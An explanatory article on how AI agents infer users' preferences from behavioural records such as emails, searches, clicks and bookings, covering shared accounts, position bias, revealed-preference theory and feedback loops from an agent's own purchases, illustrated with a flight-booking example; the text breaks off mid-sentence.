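# Inferring What a User Wants from Past Behaviour: Limits for AI Agents, and When to Ask

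## How agents turn past behaviour into guesses about goals

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching the web, filling in forms, sending messages and, in some products, making payments. A chatbot, by contrast, only answers. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an email from a colleague. A chatbot can help word a reply, whereas an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer by itself. To do this, the agent has to guess what the user wants, and agents increasingly base such guesses on records of what the user did before.

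A *behavioural record* is the stored trace of activity on a user's accounts and devices, such as searches, clicks, purchases and bookings. This activity is usually, but not always, the user's own. A *preference* is a user's ranking of one option over another, all things considered. An *inferred goal* is what an agent concludes the user wants from a task when the user has not said it. If someone types "dinner near my hotel" and the agent looks only for vegetarian restaurants because it found a string of vegetarian orders, then vegetarian food is part of the inferred goal.

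The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. Explicit statements tend to be more informative, but users make few of them, so designers often rely on implicit preferences. In the survey's formal model, an ordinary agent follows a policy π(a | s, h), a rule for picking an action *a* given the outside situation *s* (the request, the search results) and the agent's internal state *h* (retrieved memories, reasoning so far). A personalized agent follows π(a | s, h, p), where *p* stands for this user's preferences. No agent has direct access to *p*, so it acts on an estimate, p̂, computed from the data it holds about the user. Any mistake in computing p̂ therefore carries over into what the agent does.

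### What current assistants read and do

In January 2026, Google released a test version of Personal Intelligence to paying subscribers in the United States. The feature links the Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search activity, and is off by default. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes asking Gemini for the tyre size of the family minivan while in line at a tyre shop. Gemini also suggested an all-weather option, citing road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in the family's photos.

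*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed, by orders of magnitude, the million tokens (fragments of text) that Google's Gemini 3 model could take in at once. The system therefore searches for the pieces that look relevant and gives the model only those. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip, the model looks for the trip in recent emails and then for past restaurant reservations "to understand what you love". The model can retrieve the hotel, but it has to infer what the user loves from the reservations, which is a much bigger step than the description suggests.

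During 2026 the products moved from answering questions to acting. Google released the agent Gemini Spark in May, renamed it Tasks in October and made it free in six countries on 17 November (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). By 3 December, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) had reported an extension to 184 more markets. Tasks books travel, makes purchases and telephones businesses. It draws on emails, calendar, photos, files, passwords and payment cards, and Google designed it to pause for the user's approval before steps such as clicking "Buy" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*). It also asks about some things it cannot settle alone. When shopping for a USB-C charger, it asked the user about wattage and colour before it paid.

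Google Search is also drawing on more of its users' personal data. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that AI Mode began reading users' spending in Google Wallet on 23 November, with access to Drive documents and a fuller link to the Gemini app due within weeks. Google tells users on a help page that connecting Gmail and Photos gives all its Search services, including Flights and Hotels, access to them. A user who connects an inbox for better restaurant tips therefore also gives flight search access to it. Sood (2026) found in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that the company's privacy policy also lets it use information people share through Personal Intelligence to personalize advertising.

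Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse sends emails, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates, and Meta promises to keep conversations with it away from the company's advertising systems. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can act on details that a person mentioned only once, and can turn a recipe video that the person saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Making that list involves a guess that the person means to cook the recipe.

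OpenAI's equivalent is the "dot", an assistant inside ChatGPT that reviews connected apps between conversations. Southern (2026) describes this background work as read-only in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a user who bought a television a few weeks earlier. The dot finds that the price has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

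### Why use the record at all

Agents have good reason to read all this, because people type so little. Venkatachary points out that someone who searches for "running shoes" usually wants the brands and styles they like, not a list of bestsellers. 9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’* quotes Google's promise that with AI Mode you need not "constantly explain your preferences or existing plans". A request for a flight in March leaves out the departure airport, the dates, the luggage, the seat, the most the traveller would pay and whether a stop is acceptable. A human travel agent who asked a regular client all those questions every time would soon lose the client.

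An agent can't understand some requests without the user's history. In a February preview of Gemini's work inside phone apps, Google (2026) suggested asking it to "reorder your last meal on DoorDash", a food delivery service. The request refers directly to a past order, so the agent only has to look it up. The history can also include things the user has said. Woodward gives the example of a user correcting Gemini by saying "Remember, I prefer window seats". If the agent picks a window seat next time, it is following a stated wish and has inferred very little.

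An agent that ignored the record would still have to guess. It would fall back on some default, perhaps what most customers choose, and so would be guessing about one person from the behaviour of strangers. Ten of the traveller's own bookings are surely better evidence. It is harder to say how much better from the companies' accounts, which mostly describe episodes that went well. Woodward concedes that Google's testing has not eliminated mistakes, and Venkatachary's paper lists known ones.

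### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a March flight to Lisbon. In the traveller's inbox, the agent finds ten earlier flight bookings, all for the cheapest fare and all with one stop. Once the airport and dates are settled, the agent must choose between a one-stop flight for €90 and a nonstop flight for €150. The traveller has said nothing about price or stops.

An agent that goes by the record will probably infer the goal "get to Lisbon as cheaply as possible" and buy the €90 ticket. That may be exactly what the traveller wants. But between ten emails and a purchase there are five separate claims, and the purchase is justified only if all of them hold:

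1. A system logged an event.
2. This user caused the event.
3. The event expressed a preference.
4. The preference still holds and fits this request.
5. The agent may act on it.

Logging is often the safe step, but a confirmation email proves only that somebody paid for a ticket, not that anybody flew. The log can also be incomplete. If the traveller books nonstop flights by telephone, or through a work account that the agent cannot see, the ten emails are an unrepresentative sample of how this person travels. The same problem can arise with a complete inbox if the retrieval system fetches only part of it.

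Even if the log is sound, some of the ten tickets may have been for a brother who is always short of money, or a partner who shares the account may have booked them. The emails would then be good evidence about the brother or partner rather than the user.

Suppose next that the traveller made every booking and took every flight. Economists infer preferences from choices using a method called *revealed preference*, which assumes that people choose what they prefer among the available options. The bookings are therefore evidence that the traveller prefers connecting flights only if nonstop ones were available. There may have been no nonstop flight on those routes, or an employer may have refused to pay for one. The traveller may also choose a connection freely and regret it during every layover. A user's *reflective preference* is what they would endorse on consideration, and it can differ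 from what they choose in the moment while looking at a list of fares.

A real preference can also go out of date. *Preference drift* is a change over time in what a user wants, and it makes older records misleading. The traveller may now have a better salary, for example, or a bad back. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reports that Google plans for users to correct AI Mode with remarks such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian". This helps if the user notices that AI Mode is still using the old diet. A preference may also be current but irrelevant to the task. A person who likes saving money on weekend trips may not want to do so when travelling to a wedding that starts two hours after landing. *Over-personalization* is applying personal information to a request where it does not belong.

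Xu and colleagues divide an agent's data in a similar way, into historical data, which exist before the task begins, and interaction data, which arise during it. In their survey, they write that "historical data defines who the user is", while interaction data determine how the agent should act now. The claim about interaction data seems right and is a useful rule, but ten plane tickets are not much evidence of who a user is.

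An agent can be right about everything so far and still lack the authority to buy the ticket. The user can grant that authority through a *confirmation*, which is approval of a goal or action the agent has proposed, or a *standing permission*, which is approval given once for a class of future actions. (A *clarifying question* instead asks the user to choose between possible goals, or to describe them, before the agent acts.) Current products already distinguish reading from acting. AI Mode can read a connected Wallet account but cannot move the money in it. Muse's users decide whether it may only read their mail or also send mail on their behalf. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate program called Sentinel that lets low-risk tasks through and stops to ask before anything consequential.

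Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A better log doesn't help when a preference changed last month. A longer log doesn't help much when the user is following an employer's travel rules, because an eleventh and a twelfth cheap booking would make the pattern look firmer without making the reason for it any clearer. An agent that combines the five claims into a single level of confidence cannot tell which of them is weak, so it cannot know what to check or ask.

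### Prediction, preference and permission

If a traveller has booked ten one-stop flights in a row, an agent can reasonably predict that the next booking will be one-stop too. That prediction can be accurate even when the agent is badly wrong about what the traveller prefers. If an employer paid for all ten trips and allowed only the cheapest fare, the agent could predict the next business booking very well. But the traveller might still take a nonstop flight when free to choose, and the trip to Lisbon in March might be a holiday.

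The difference matters more for an agent than for a system that recommends films. When a recommendation is poor, the user ignores it and picks something else, and that choice is at least some evidence of the error. An agent that buys the €90 ticket makes the choice itself, so the traveller never picks between the two fares and nothing tests the prediction. The confirmation email then adds an eleventh cheap one-stop flight to the inbox. Xu and colleagues describe personalization as a closed loop, in which the outcomes of an agent's actions refine its estimate of the user's preferences. Unless the system marks that email as the result of the agent's choice, it will treat the agent's guess as new evidence about the traveller.

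Permission is separate from preference. The agent might know for certain that this traveller prefers the nonstop and still lack authority to spend €150, because the traveller wanted to check dates with a friend before anyone paid. A traveller who says "book either, I don't mind" has given permission while expressing hardly any preference. The survey's formula for a personalized agent includes a term for what the user prefers but no separate term for what the user has allowed, so designers have to add a rule about which actions the agent may take.

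The request to "book" a flight gives the agent some authority, but the agent does not know whether this covers both fares or only the kind the traveller had in mind. If it gets this wrong, the traveller is likely to bear the cost. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the help page for the phone feature that reorders meals, makes users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

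## Checking what a search or browsing record shows

Before an agent can reason about anyone's taste, it needs to establish who searched, clicked or paid and for whom, whether any purchase was later cancelled or returned, and what the user did that left no record. Mistakes about these facts can be explained without a theory of preference, and a friend of the user would often spot them at once.

Google described a number of these mistakes when it launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026, and Venkatachary lists eight kinds. Gemini may plan a whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. In both cases the record was right about the past, and the mistake was applying it to the present. The other six kinds concern the record itself or Gemini's reading of it. Google gives examples of each mistake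 but doesn't report how often they happen.

### Activity that belongs to someone else

In one of Google's examples, Gemini infers from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user enjoys heavy metal, and suggests concerts nearby. The user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. Venkatachary groups this with shared household accounts for services such as YouTube, but the remedies differ. Working out who was using the account helps when somebody else did the watching, but not when the user bought a present.

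It used to be normal for people to share a computer. White, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *From Devices to People*, studied American households' searches from mid-2011 to mid-2013, on computers where monitoring software required people to indicate who was searching. The researchers therefore knew who had searched on each of about 1.7 million machines. More than one person had searched on 56.5% of them, and the average was 2.39 people. A search engine that recognized only the machine, such as by a browser cookie, would have treated a whole family as one user with very broad interests.

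Shared machines had more activity, and it was spread more evenly over the week. The researchers measured this spread as H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> / log 7, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of a machine's searches made on day i of the week. H is 0 when all searches fall on the same day of the week and 1 when they are split equally across all seven. It rose with the number of people using the machine. White and colleagues used such clues to predict whether a machine had several users and how many. They then sorted the old searches into one group per person and assigned each new search to a group. *Personalizing Search on Shared Devices* (White and Hassan Awadallah, 2015) examines how to use such sorting to personalize results.

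An even spread is only a clue, since one person on rotating shifts could produce it too. The 56.5% figure also dates from when families commonly shared a computer. Most people now have their own phone and sign in under their own name, so the share of mixed records is probably much lower today. Some records are evidently still mixed, since Google still lists household accounts as a problem.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste, and that most memory systems store the purchase without noting this. Their system stores each claim about the user with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. In one of their examples, the memory includes the fact that the user's partner is vegetarian, but the system leaves this out when it passes on information for the user's own dinner order.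 The concert tickets would likewise stay in the memory, marked as applying only to the brother's birthday.

With this design, Lu and colleagues got better results than other memory systems on two benchmarks, one of personalized answers and one of tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. But the labels are still a language model's guesses. The researchers enforced the format of the records in the model's training examples but did not check whether the contents were true. If nothing in the inbox connects the tickets with a birthday, the model has no basis for writing "for the brother" in the scope field.

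In a harder example from Google, Woodward imagines a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might infer that the user loves golf, but the user goes because they love their son, who plays. There is no shared account or gift purchase to explain the record. The user really was at the course repeatedly, and every extra photo makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. A different kind of evidence would help, such as whether the user ever holds a club in the pictures or has ever booked a round alone. Venkatachary also reports that Gemini sometimes mistakes a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend, which will make it harder to work out whom an activity was for.

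The traveller's ten flight bookings are easier to check because airlines print the passenger's name on the confirmation. The agent compares these names with the account holder's and finds that three of the tickets were for a brother. The remaining seven are all cheapest-fare, one-stop flights, so the pattern still holds, but with less evidence to support it. The agent can keep the other three as evidence for any later trip that the traveller books for the brother.

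### Searches made from worry or curiosity

People search for things they fear, things they have just heard about and things a teacher told them to look up. Someone who searches for the symptoms of diabetes, for example, may have diabetes, be afraid of it, look after someone who has it or be writing an essay about it.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in January 2026. A language model sorted the conversations by purpose and by the person they concerned, using summaries without names. In over 40% of them, people asked for general information, such as how a drug works. Nearly one in five dealt with particular symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those concerned somebody other than the user, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Questions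 about infants' and children's health and development alone made up 6.8% of the conversations about symptoms.

So an agent that took every question about symptoms as a fact about the user would be wrong at least one time in seven. It might do worse with a search log, because people often tell a chatbot that they are asking about someone else, such as a daughter, whereas a search for "fever three days" doesn't show who is ill. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also suspect that a personal worry prompted some of the general questions, which an agent would miss if it dismissed them all as curiosity.

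The device and the time of day are weak evidence of what a user wants. On desktop computers, academic work and medical paperwork were among the most common purposes, while on phones they were near the bottom and questions about symptoms came second. Personal questions rose in the evening and at night. But these are averages over half a million conversations, and many people don't fit them, such as students who write essays on their phones late at night.

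According to Venkatachary, Google's Gemini aims not to make assumptions about a user's health unless the user raises the subject. Most curiosity is about less sensitive things, where no such rule applies, such as the price of a yacht, the plot of a film, or an ex-colleague's new employer. A designer might count a search as an interest only if the user repeats it or it leads to some action. Action is the better test, because repetition can reflect worry, as when an anxious person looks up the same mole twenty times.

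### Returns, gaps and lost corrections

A user buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day. Gemini finds the order confirmation and recommends the second book. Venkatachary reports that Gemini "often assumes that a transaction record equals a completed action", and it makes the same assumption about cancelled reservations and events the user never attended.

This is one of the more tractable errors, because the missing fact often exists somewhere. Shops send refund notices and restaurants confirm cancellations, usually with the same order or booking number, so an agent can look for a later message before it relies on an earlier one. It will still miss a book handed back over the counter. And a return is itself ambiguous: the user may have hated the book, or may have been given a second copy by an aunt. The refund cancels the evidence that the user wanted to keep this copy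 and does not show dislike. (A purchase that the user keeps and regrets is another matter, since the record of it is correct.)

Other activity is missing from the records the agent reads, such as flights that a traveller books by telephone. Google warns that if you ask Gemini to summarize last month's activities, it may have information on only a fraction of them. An incomplete summary does limited harm if the user reads it, since the user remembers the month. The risk is greater when an agent draws conclusions from what is missing. For example, it might find no nonstop flights in the inbox and conclude that the traveller never takes them. That conclusion is sound only if a nonstop booking would have appeared there. The agent can partly check this by looking for signs of missing flights, such as hotel bookings in cities to which the traveller has no ticket.

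Comparing sources helps, but they can be wrong in different ways. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes a test that gives a system five sources about the same behaviour: a profile, a planner, the person's own account, an objective log and a device log. A profile can be out of date, a planner can include things the person never got round to, people misreport what they did, and a device may have recorded nothing. If a planner lists a run every morning and the person's watch shows none, the person may have skipped the runs or not worn the watch. The test also scores whether a system declines to answer when the sources don't settle the matter, which seems right.

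In the last two errors on Google's list, Gemini has the relevant fact but mishandles it. It may treat an application deadline as past when it is still to come, or suggest a steakhouse a week after the user says "I don't usually eat steak". Venkatachary says this happens more with ambiguous requests. It is a serious weakness because Google's remedy for nearly every other error on the list is for the user to correct Gemini.

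According to Woodward, Gemini tries to show which emails or photos it used so that users can spot mistakes, and users can ask when it doesn't. A recommendation for a metal concert is puzzling on its own, but if Gemini also shows the receipt it used, the user knows immediately what went wrong.

### Clicks and the order of results

Even when the right person clicked out of real interest and the record is complete, the click depends on where the result appeared on the page. This is because of *position bias*, the tendency to click what a system has ranked high.

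In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues gave 34 Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google and got usable eye-movement recordings from 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They may have done so because Google's first result was usually the better one.

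To find out, the researchers ran a second round with 22 students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. One group saw Google's normal order, one saw the top two results swapped, and one saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges, who didn't know the original order, then rated how promising the results looked from their titles and snippets.

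In the swapped group, the judges preferred the top result in 28 cases. In those cases, the students clicked only the top result 15 times and only the second result once. In 36 other cases, the judges preferred the second result, but the students clicked only the top result 10 times and only the second 7 times. If order made no difference, they should have favoured the second result here as clearly as they favoured the top one in the first 28 cases. Joachims and colleagues call this preference for the top result trust bias, because people rely on the search engine to have put the best result first.

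When the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students did look further for better results. Clicks therefore reflect both what people want and what the search engine showed them. The experiments used few people and a plain page of links from 2005, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to current search pages, but any record of choices from a ranked list has the same problem.

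#### Correcting for position

The simplest correction separates looking from clicking. If nobody clicks a result without looking at it, then

P(click) = P(look) × P(click | look),

where the last term is the probability that someone who looks at the result goes on to click it. That term is the nearest thing to the result's own appeal, and dividing the click rate by the look rate recovers it. Take two results, A near the top of the page and B further down:

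| Result | Clicks per 100 displays | Looks per 100 displays | Clicks per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 70 | 35 / 70 = 0.5 |
| B | 14 | 20 | 14 / 20 = 0.7 |

A got two and a half times as many clicks as B because most people never got as far as B. Among people who saw both, B would probably get more clicks.

The reversal depends heavily on the estimate of how many people looked. If 28 in 100 had looked at B, it would have 0.5 clicks per look and tie with A, and at 30 in 100 it would fall behind. The difference between 0.5 and 0.7 could also easily be chance after only 100 displays, when B's score is based on 20 looks, but that is very unlikely after 10,000 displays.

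The formula also assumes that a person who looks at a result is equally likely to click it in any position, which the swapped results show is false. Part of A's 0.5 may come from trust in the top position. If so, a full correction would put B further ahead. There may also be an error in B's favour. Joachims and colleagues found that people settled for less relevant results when the others on the page were worse, so if the results around B were poor, some of its 0.7 is due to them.

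A search company can estimate look rates by showing the same result in different positions to many people. An agent reading one person's history usually can't, but another method from the same experiments is likely to work better there. People mostly read from the top down, so someone who clicks the first, third and fifth results has probably seen the second and fourth and passed over them. The agent can infer that the person found the third result more promising than the second, and the fifth more promising than both the second and the fourth. In the first round of the experiment, these inferences agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. Random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

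The method needs a record of the results a person passed over, and it learns nothing from a click on the top result because there is nothing above it to skip. Many fare sites list the cheapest flight first, so someone who took the top result seven times may have been choosing the cheapest flight or just clicking the top of the list. The traveller's seven confirmation emails also lack the record the method needs, since each shows only the flight the traveller bought and not the others on the page.

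### How accurate inferred profiles have been

Most of the evidence on how far all these errors distort the picture of a person comes from advertising. Advertising companies have inferred people's interests from their activity for decades, and some let people see what they inferred.

In October 2014, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 481 people and compared the age and sex they reported with those shown on Google's settings page (*The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, 2018). For people who were signed in, the profile based on Google's own services had the sex right for 66%, wrong for 5% and blank for 29%. It had the age right for 67% and wrong for 9%. So when Google showed a guess, it was right about nine times in ten, partly because it left the doubtful cases blank. For people who weren't signed in, the profile based on browsing across the web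 had the age right for 11% and wrong for another 11%, so about half its guesses were right.

In the survey, Google correctly identified the sex of 54% of the 28 signed-in people who shared their accounts, compared with 66% overall. One would expect sharing to lower accuracy, but 28 people are too few to establish that it does, and the researchers found no statistically reliable link between the two.

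Interests are harder to check than age or sex because they are vaguer and depend on the user's opinion. Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, had 220 people in the United States and Pakistan install a browser extension that collected their profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers. Facebook listed 524 interests for the average user and Google 42. Participants rated the relevance of 20 interests drawn at random from their own profiles, excluding one broker's. They were strongly interested in only 27% of them. The other 73% weren't necessarily wrong, because the ratings used a five-point scale and a mild interest in cricket, for example, would have fallen in that group.

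Bashir and colleagues also tried to trace the interests to their sources. Participants' browsing and searches over the previous 100 days could account for about 45% of a typical Google profile and less than 9% of the others. The rest must have come from older activity, other devices or outside sources such as data brokers. Someone trying to correct such a profile would not know which event to dispute.

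*How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke, Golla and two co-authors, 2023) reports more favourable results from a later study. In May 2022, 133 Google users were shown the interests listed on their own settings page, typically about 180 each. The list was moderately or extremely accurate according to 65 of them, somewhat accurate according to 50, and slightly or not at all accurate according to 18. In their explanations, though, 54 mentioned wrong entries. One said they had never looked at anime or bread makers, and another had "moved on" from everything listed. A third said that some searches were one-offs and some were for other people, and that "Google can't tell the difference".

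The two results can both be true because people judge a whole list more leniently than single entries. They reject many entries when asked about ones picked at random, but a list of 180 can feel about right even with dozens of mistakes in it. The entries on Google's list were also broad. Before they saw it, the participants in Farke and Golla's study had labelled a sample of their own activities with the interests they thought Google would infer. Only about a quarter of those labels appeared on Google's page. The rest were often missing because people had written something narrower, such as the name of a game or a team where Google had "sports".

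That breadth is a reason for an agent not to rely on these figures. "Travel" may be an accurate interest and still not help an agent choose between a €90 flight and a €150 one. A narrower guess can also be wrong in more ways. Buying the wrong ticket is more serious than showing someone a badly targeted advertisement, which one participant shrugged off as only an annoyance.

Research on newer AI products has mostly addressed other questions. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI assistants that run inside a web browser. The researchers gave the assistants clues to a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then checked whether they picked up the clues and used them in later answers. Four did so for all five traits. The test shows that such assistants build profiles, but it doesn't measure how well the profiles fit real people, because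 the researchers supplied the clues.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw conclusions from the ChatGPT histories of 18 people, who then judged 215 of these conclusions. On the whole the participants were more curious than upset, but most found at least one conclusion uncomfortable, commonly because it was wrong or gave a distorted view of them. In the study's example, a user asks for help with a note to her manager about sick leave. From this and related messages, the system infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill, with a stated confidence of 78%. The study can't establish an error rate, because it had only 18 participants and the researchers selected conclusions partly for their sensitivity.

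The tool built for the study may be more useful than the numbers. It separates what the user wrote from what the system concluded, and links every conclusion to the messages it is based on. A user can then accept that she asked for help with the note and still reject the claim about pressure.

### When software writes the record

Some entries in a behavioural record don't reflect a decision anyone made at the time. For example, a subscription renews every month and generates a receipt, or a video site plays the next clip while the viewer is in the kitchen. AI agents are now adding more misleading entries, because their bookings and searches look just like a person's.

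Software also selects some of what goes into a user's record. ChatGPT can store short notes about a user for later conversations, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the notes in 80 people's data. Only 4.1% of them came from a participant asking ChatGPT to remember something. The system created the rest unprompted, when it judged that a detail would be useful later. The notes may well be accurate, since they draw on what people wrote. But a model selected most of them, so an agent shouldn't give them the same weight as something the user chose to save.

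*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, using posts from Moltbook, a social network where every poster is an AI agent that a person has set up with private instructions. The study covers 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the network's first twelve days, starting on 28 January 2026. It argues that no outsider can tell from a post alone whether the agent came up with it or its owner dictated it, because some hidden instruction could always have produced the same words at the same time. Speed is a partial exception, because an agent that reacts to news faster than a person could type an instruction probably acted by itself.

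They then measured how learning from such records affects a model. They trained a click model of the type described above, which separates position from appeal, on the agents' upvotes. They ranked the agents by outside signs of reliability, such as a verified email address and a reputation score, and gradually replaced high-ranking agents in the training data with low-ranking ones. When half the data came from the low-ranking group, the model's AUC fell by 8.5%, from 0.640 to 0.586. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen upvoted post above one without an upvote. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost almost two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

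In that comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues showed that worse agents make worse training data than better ones, on one very new site. They did not compare agents with people, so their result gives no estimate of how far an assistant's purchases distort the profile of the person it works for. The argument about hidden instructions still applies, because anyone who sees only a booking can't know whether the traveller picked the flight, told an agent to pick it or left the choice to the agent.

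#### The agent's own choices as evidence

If the agent buys the €90 ticket to Lisbon, that purchase becomes the eleventh cheap booking in the inbox. If it books four more trips the same way, the inbox will hold fifteen confirmations, all cheap and all with one stop. Only seven of these are the traveller's choices, because three are the brother's and five are the agent's. An agent that counts emails will treat all fifteen as the traveller's and become more confident that the traveller prefers cheap trips with one stop.

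The agent has learned nothing about the traveller's preference from the five purchases. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. An agent acting on the old record would have bought the cheap flights whether or not the traveller preferred them, so the purchases are equally likely either way. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the agent's estimate should not change.

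If the loop isn't corrected, the agent also becomes less likely to get the evidence that could break it. As it grows more confident, it has less reason to ask, so the traveller has fewer chances to mention stops. Ranked lists can produce a milder version of this loop, in which a system puts a result on top because people clicked it, and the top position then draws more clicks.

The remedy is mostly record-keeping. Besides marking a purchase as its own, an agent should record on whose behalf it acted, which alternatives it considered and which of them the user saw. When it next estimates the user's preferences, it should ignore its own choices and count the user's reactions to them. If the traveller cancels the one-stop flight and buys the nonstop, that is strong evidence, but silence is weak evidence at best, because people often don't notice what they were not offered.

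The label has to be added when the agent acts, because the airline's email will look the same whether a person or an agent made the booking. The label also helps only agents that can read it. If a traveller books through one company's agent and lets another company's agent read the inbox, the second agent will see the bookings with no sign that software made them.

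## Inferring preferences from choices

Suppose the agent has made all these checks, and the seven remaining bookings are the traveller's own. Each time, the traveller bought the cheapest ticket, which had one stop. The agent still has to infer what the traveller prefers from these purchases. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1930s and AI researchers since about 2000, and even a perfect record of choices is not enough to establish a person's preferences.

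### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to study what consumers want without measuring anything in their heads. Earlier economists had derived choices from preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal representation of them.

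Inferring preferences from choices requires the choices to be consistent. Samuelson's condition is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: someone who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available, as long as their preferences stay the same. Suppose a passenger picks an aisle seat when a window seat is also free. If they pick a window seat on the next flight, when aisle, window and middle seats are all free, they violate the axiom. Picking a window seat on a third flight is consistent with the axiom if no aisle seats are left.

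The axiom allows any taste, as long as the person sticks to it. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases passes a related test, some utility function (a rule that scores every option) could have produced all of them. Usually many different functions could have. The traveller's seven bookings pass because the traveller did the same thing every time, but passing shows only that at least one set of preferences fits.

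A person with consistent preferences can also fail the test. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gave the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest just doesn't want to take the last one. An observer who treats "an apple" and "the last apple" as the same option would wrongly conclude that the guest prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing.

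### Beliefs and limits

Sen also objected to the word "reveal". According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen argued that a person can reveal a preference only if they have some inner state to reveal, and their behaviour may not express that state. People sometimes act to hide what they want. For example, a traveller might book the cheapest flight so that colleagues won't think them extravagant.

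The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), arguing that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. A choice depends on what a person believes as well as what they prefer. Suppose two travellers buy the same one-stop ticket to Rome. One knows about the nonstop flight and doesn't think it's worth the money. The other would have paid for it but wrongly believes it doesn't run on Tuesdays. They made the same purchase despite having opposite preferences, so an observer has to know what each traveller believes before inferring what they prefer.

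Hausman thinks economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that they had to avoid unobservable mental states. The problem is especially clear in game theory, because a player's best move depends on how much they would like outcomes that only another player can bring about. Similarly, travellers can't choose whether their plane lands on time, so no purchase directly shows how much they mind being late.

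Choices also depend on constraints. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford tells an old joke about an economist and a friend who walk past a sports car dealership. The friend says they would like one of the cars, and the economist replies "No you wouldn't", because otherwise the friend would have bought one. The friend meant that they would like one if they had the money.

Samuelson's theory avoids this mistake by comparing a purchase only with other things the person could afford. The economist in the joke forgets the budget. An agent reading an inbox can easily do the same, because a confirmation email shows the price the traveller paid but not the most they could have paid.

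### Two explanations of seven bookings

Consider two hypotheses about the traveller:

- **Money first.** The traveller cares more about money than time and takes the cheapest flight.
- **Nonstop with a limit.** The traveller prefers nonstop flights and would pay €60 extra for one, but on those trips could not spend more than €100 on a ticket.

Suppose that on all seven trips the one-stop flight cost less than €100 and the nonstop cost more. A money-first traveller would have bought the one-stop flight every time, and so would a traveller with the limit, who had no other choice.

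The rule for updating on evidence is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. As with the agent's own purchases, it is 1 here, because (leaving aside occasional slips) both hypotheses predict the seven bookings with certainty. The odds therefore don't move. If the agent thought at the start that "money first" was 60% likely, it should still think so after seven bookings, and after seventy.

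The bookings are strong evidence against a third hypothesis, that the traveller prefers nonstop flights, knew about them and could easily have paid for them. But they don't show which of the other two hypotheses is right, and this matters if the traveller gets a better job and no longer has the €100 limit. A traveller who cares most about saving money would still want the €90 flight to Lisbon, while one who prefers nonstop flights would now want the €150 nonstop.

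### When the agent is wrong about the options

An agent that forgets about the limit will confidently learn something false. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in robots that learn what people want by watching them. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they noticed. The robot assumes that the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

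The robot in their paper uses a common model of a person who mostly, but not always, picks the best option:

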